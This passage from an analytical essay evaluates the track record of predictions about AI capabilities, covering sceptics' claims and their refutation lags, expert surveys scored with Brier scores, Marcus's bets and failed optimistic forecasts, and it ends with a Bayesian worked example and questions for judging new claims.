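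| Hofstadter: no program that only plays chess will beat everyone | 1979 | 1997 | 18 |
| Pinker and Prince: the past tense needs rules | 1988 | 2018 | 30 |
| Hut: Go may take a hundred years | 1997 | 2016 | 19 |
| Elson and colleagues: software can't tell cats from dogs | 2007 | 2008 | 1 |
| Karpathy: small photographs, not much above 85–90% | 2011 | 2015 | 4 |
| Levesque and colleagues: text statistics won't solve Winograd schemas | 2012 | 2019 | 7 |
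| Arai: AI can't handle questions that need a broad grasp of meaning | 2016 | 2026 | 10 |
| Chollet: ARC puzzles are beyond existing techniques | 2019 | 2024 | 5 |
| Bender and Koller: pure language models can't add | 2020 | 2020 | 0 |
| Marcus and Davis: GPT-3's everyday blunders | 2020 | 2023 | 3 |
| LeCun: text can't teach that objects move with a table | 2022 | 2023 | 1 |
| Valmeekam and colleagues: language models can't plan | 2023 | 2025 | 2 |
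| Dziri and colleagues: written steps won't fix long multiplication | 2023 | 2025 | 2 |

The median lag is 24.5 years for the six claims from before 2000 and 2.5 years for the ten later ones. A drop of this kind would appear even if nothing had sped up, because a claim from 2023 can only be in the table if machines refuted it within three years.

Suppose that machines have always met claims at the same rate, with half of them falling within 20 years. The share met after t years is then 1 − 2^(−t/20). Someone who looks back from 2026 and counts only the claims already met would find this:

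| Claims made in | Share met by 2026 | Median lag of those met |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 88% | 16.6 years |
| 1986 | 75% | 13.6 years |
| 2006 | 50% | 8.3 years |
| 2016 | 29% | 4.6 years |
| 2021 | 16% | 2.4 years |

The median falls by a factor of seven although the true rate never changes.

A fairer comparison gives every claim the same amount of time and includes those that are still open. None of the eight claims from before 2000 was refuted within five years, if we include Moravec's remark about one-year-olds and French's argument about the Turing test. Five of the eight from 2000 to 2020 were refuted that quickly, counting Kapor's bet as open. So some of the acceleration is probably real. But a quick refutation helps make a recent claim famous, so five out of eight is surely too high as a general rate.

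With enough claims, a Kaplan–Meier estimator makes better use of the open ones because it counts each for as long as it has been observed. AI Impacts used this method for mathematical conjectures. Suppose four of ten claims are refuted within five years, so 60% survive that long. One of the remaining six was made too recently to follow past year five. If one of the other five is refuted by year ten, 80% of those survive, and the estimated chance of surviving ten years is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. The method can't correct for selective memory, and AI Impacts warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it.

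### Lists fixed in advance

Listing predictions before anyone knows the results avoids selective memory. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers when 32 tasks would become feasible, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Levermore (2023) scored the answers in February 2023, allowing five and a half years for each task to become feasible and another year for someone to do it. Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected about nine tasks to be done by then and judged that ten had been.

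The researchers were too optimistic about games and robots and too pessimistic about language and code, and these errors cancel out in the total. They had given eight tasks at least an even chance, but only four were done. The other four were three kinds of computer game and the laundry. They had given the remaining 24 tasks less than an even chance, but six were done: transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering two kinds of open question, explaining a program's moves in a game, and making new video of a scene from a different angle.

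Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and the result (1 if it happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away (0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29), or if the dates had been shuffled among the tasks (0.31). They did only a little better than answering 50% every time, but they knew something about which tasks would come first. Some of the marking is open to dispute. According to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a discussion of the results, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts thought the sorting and Python tasks shouldn't count, because the survey had specified how a network must do them.

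The largest errors came later, in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) repeated the survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers and some new tasks.

| Task | Survey | Even chance by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2019 | Met by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | 2021 | Not met by February 2023 |
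| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2051 | Met in 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose them too | 2023 | 2045 | Proofs in 2026, but people chose the problems |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Met in 2026 |

The last forecast was 24 years too late, and the people who made it had already seen GPT-4.

The surveys also asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date for a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. Yet between 2022 and 2023 the dates for the 32 specific tasks moved only one year closer on average, and 11 of them moved further away. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. Researchers asked to name a year for a 50% chance gave one 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for fixed years gave answers that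 implied 34 years. When the question was about automating all occupations rather than all tasks, the date was 2116 instead of 2047. It is hard to defend any of these dates as the experts' settled opinion.

### Marcus's concerns and bets

Gary Marcus has probably made more checkable criticisms of deep learning than anyone else. In January 2018 he listed ten concerns in "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal". He called them challenges, not impossibilities, and wanted researchers to combine deep learning with other methods rather than abandon it. He gave no dates or criteria for success, so the verdicts below are rough.

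| Deep learning in 2018, according to Marcus | December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Still true of pretraining |
| Transfers poorly to new tasks | Mostly overcome |
| Handles nested structure badly | Mostly overcome |
| Struggles with inferences a text leaves unstated | Mostly overcome |
| Isn't transparent | Still true |
| Doesn't combine well with existing knowledge | Partly overcome, since models can read documents and run programs |
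| Can't tell causes from correlations | No agreed test |
| Assumes a stable world | Partly overcome by search tools, but the weights stay fixed |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Still true |
| Is hard to build dependable systems with | Partly overcome |

Marcus grades himself more favorably. In 2024 he reviewed a later essay of his, written in 2022, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He went through about twenty statements, found none of them wrong and called the essay "right on the money". Many of the statements were too vague to be proved wrong, such as the claim that machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language. He was also generous in marking one statement, writing that driverless cars still had no commercial rollout when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix.

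Marcus's critics point to his specific examples. Scott Alexander complained that bigger models soon do whatever Marcus says they can't, and that was largely true of GPT-3's blunders. Marcus's claim that the models are unreliable has held up better, and none of those examples could settle it.

Bets with dates are easier to judge. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three out of five tasks by the end of 2029, but Musk didn't take the bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a longer list in December 2024. Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks:

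- follow a new film, and answer questions about a new novel
- write obituaries of *New York Times* quality, and legal briefs, without inventing anything
- learn almost any new video game within hours
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code
- write a Pulitzer-calibre book, and an Oscar-calibre screenplay
- make a Nobel-calibre discovery
- turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

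Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, in the opinion of judges both men accept. He pays $20,000 if he loses and receives $2,000 for charity if he wins, so the bet is only fair to him if his chance is at least 20,000/22,000, or 91%. If the tasks were independent, AI would need about an 89% chance on each one to give him that. (Marcus and Brundage warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.)

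According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus predicted early in 2025 that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Since then the evidence has moved towards Brundage on video games, checkable proofs and perhaps discovery, if the judges accept the Unique Games proof as Nobel-calibre. The coding task is less certain because AI has to do it "reliably". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated AI's success rate at 50% on software jobs that would take a person years, but at 90% only on jobs that would take hours or days. The book and the screenplay look hardest. If AI fails at both, Brundage needs it to do all of the other eight, so Marcus still has a good chance of winning.

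### When the optimists were wrong

Optimistic predictions about AI have a long record of failure too. The computer chess champion that Herbert Simon predicted arrived 30 years late. In 1967 Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, but it wasn't, by any ordinary meaning of "generation".

These quotations are a selected sample as well, and some are unreliable. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy. In the best known, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but on the same page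 he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as rough manual work and dealing with people face to face.

Ordinary researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The last group was right. Muehlhauser also notes that most early papers on AI gave no timetable, so the published forecasts may overrepresent optimists.

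In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2024 Marcus wrote that not a single radiologist had been replaced. That doesn't strictly refute Hinton's forecast, which was about performance rather than jobs. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and decide which scans to do, so a program could read images better than they do without replacing them. Hinton later said that he had meant only the reading of images and had been wrong about the timing. His advice to stop training radiologists was still bad, because it was about jobs and not just about reading images.

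Forecasts about driverless cars failed more thoroughly. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces twenty predictions that were circulating among executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true.

Brooks has also published dated predictions and scores them every January, which few forecasters do. In 2018 he wrote that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he admitted that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count it, because the cars can get help from remote staff. He has a point, since "driverless" in 2018 meant that no human would need to step in. But passengers ride with nobody at the wheel, and most people would say that his date was too late.

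The service has also grown faster than he expected. In January 2026 Waymo operated in five US cities and had promised five more that year. By September it was in 14 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The executives were wrong about the dates, but it would also have been wrong to conclude from this that driverless cars would never come.

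Some forecasts fail narrowly. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but another OpenAI model resolved the Navier–Stokes problem nine months after the deadline. The surveyed researchers were much further off, because they had expected to wait until 2050.

### A worked example

The 2016 survey gives a rough starting point for weighing a respected researcher's claim that AI will not be able to do some task within five years. Machines did six of the 24 tasks that researchers had given less than an even chance, so about 25% of such claims fail.

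The next step is to consider what supports the claim. At the survey's rate, 25 of 100 claims would fail within five years and 75 would hold. The split between kinds of support is invented, and assumes that claims based on one model's failure are refuted most easily, as happened with GPT-3.

| The claim rests on | Fail | Hold | Chance of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem that covers the systems in question | 1 | 15 | 6% |
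| Scores that have stayed near zero for years | 9 | 45 | 17% |
| One model's failure | 15 | 15 | 50% |

Under Bayes' rule, the odds that a claim will be refuted start at 25 to 75, or 1 to 3. Of the 25 claims that are refuted, 15 (60%) are based on one model's failure, as are 15 (20%) of the 75 that hold. A refuted claim is therefore three times as likely to have this basis as one that holds, so the odds for a claim that has it become 3 to 3, a probability of 50%.

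The estimate depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If progress is now so fast that half of all such claims are refuted, the same evidence puts the chance of refutation at 17% for the claim backed by a theorem, 38% for the one based on scores near zero and 75% for the one based on a single failure. The theorem also supports its claim only if developers stay within the class of systems it covers, as reasoning models showed. A flat trend is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI's models improved only from 0% to 5% on the first set of ARC puzzles between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, but o3 solved most of them later in the year GPT-4o was released.

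### Questions for a new claim

1. Which systems does it cover? "Language models can't plan" might mean the models of 2023, all models that answer without written steps, or every language model anyone will ever build.
2. What standard would count as success? Matching an average translator and never needing a post-editor are different standards, and machines met the first without clearly meeting the second.
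3. What is supposed to stop the machine? If the answer is a missing ingredient, such as knowledge of the world, it's worth asking whether training could supply it without anyone writing it down.
4. Did the critic test the best available model, with the tools and time that a person would have? Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on the 2025 olympiad paper once it could repeatedly criticise and repair its drafts.
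5. What result, by what date, would change the critic's mind? Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI is a good model. One of its tasks is to rebuild the interactive web page for a complicated economic model, on the first try and well enough that Ho would use it. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of doing this by the end of 2026 and 50% by late 2027.
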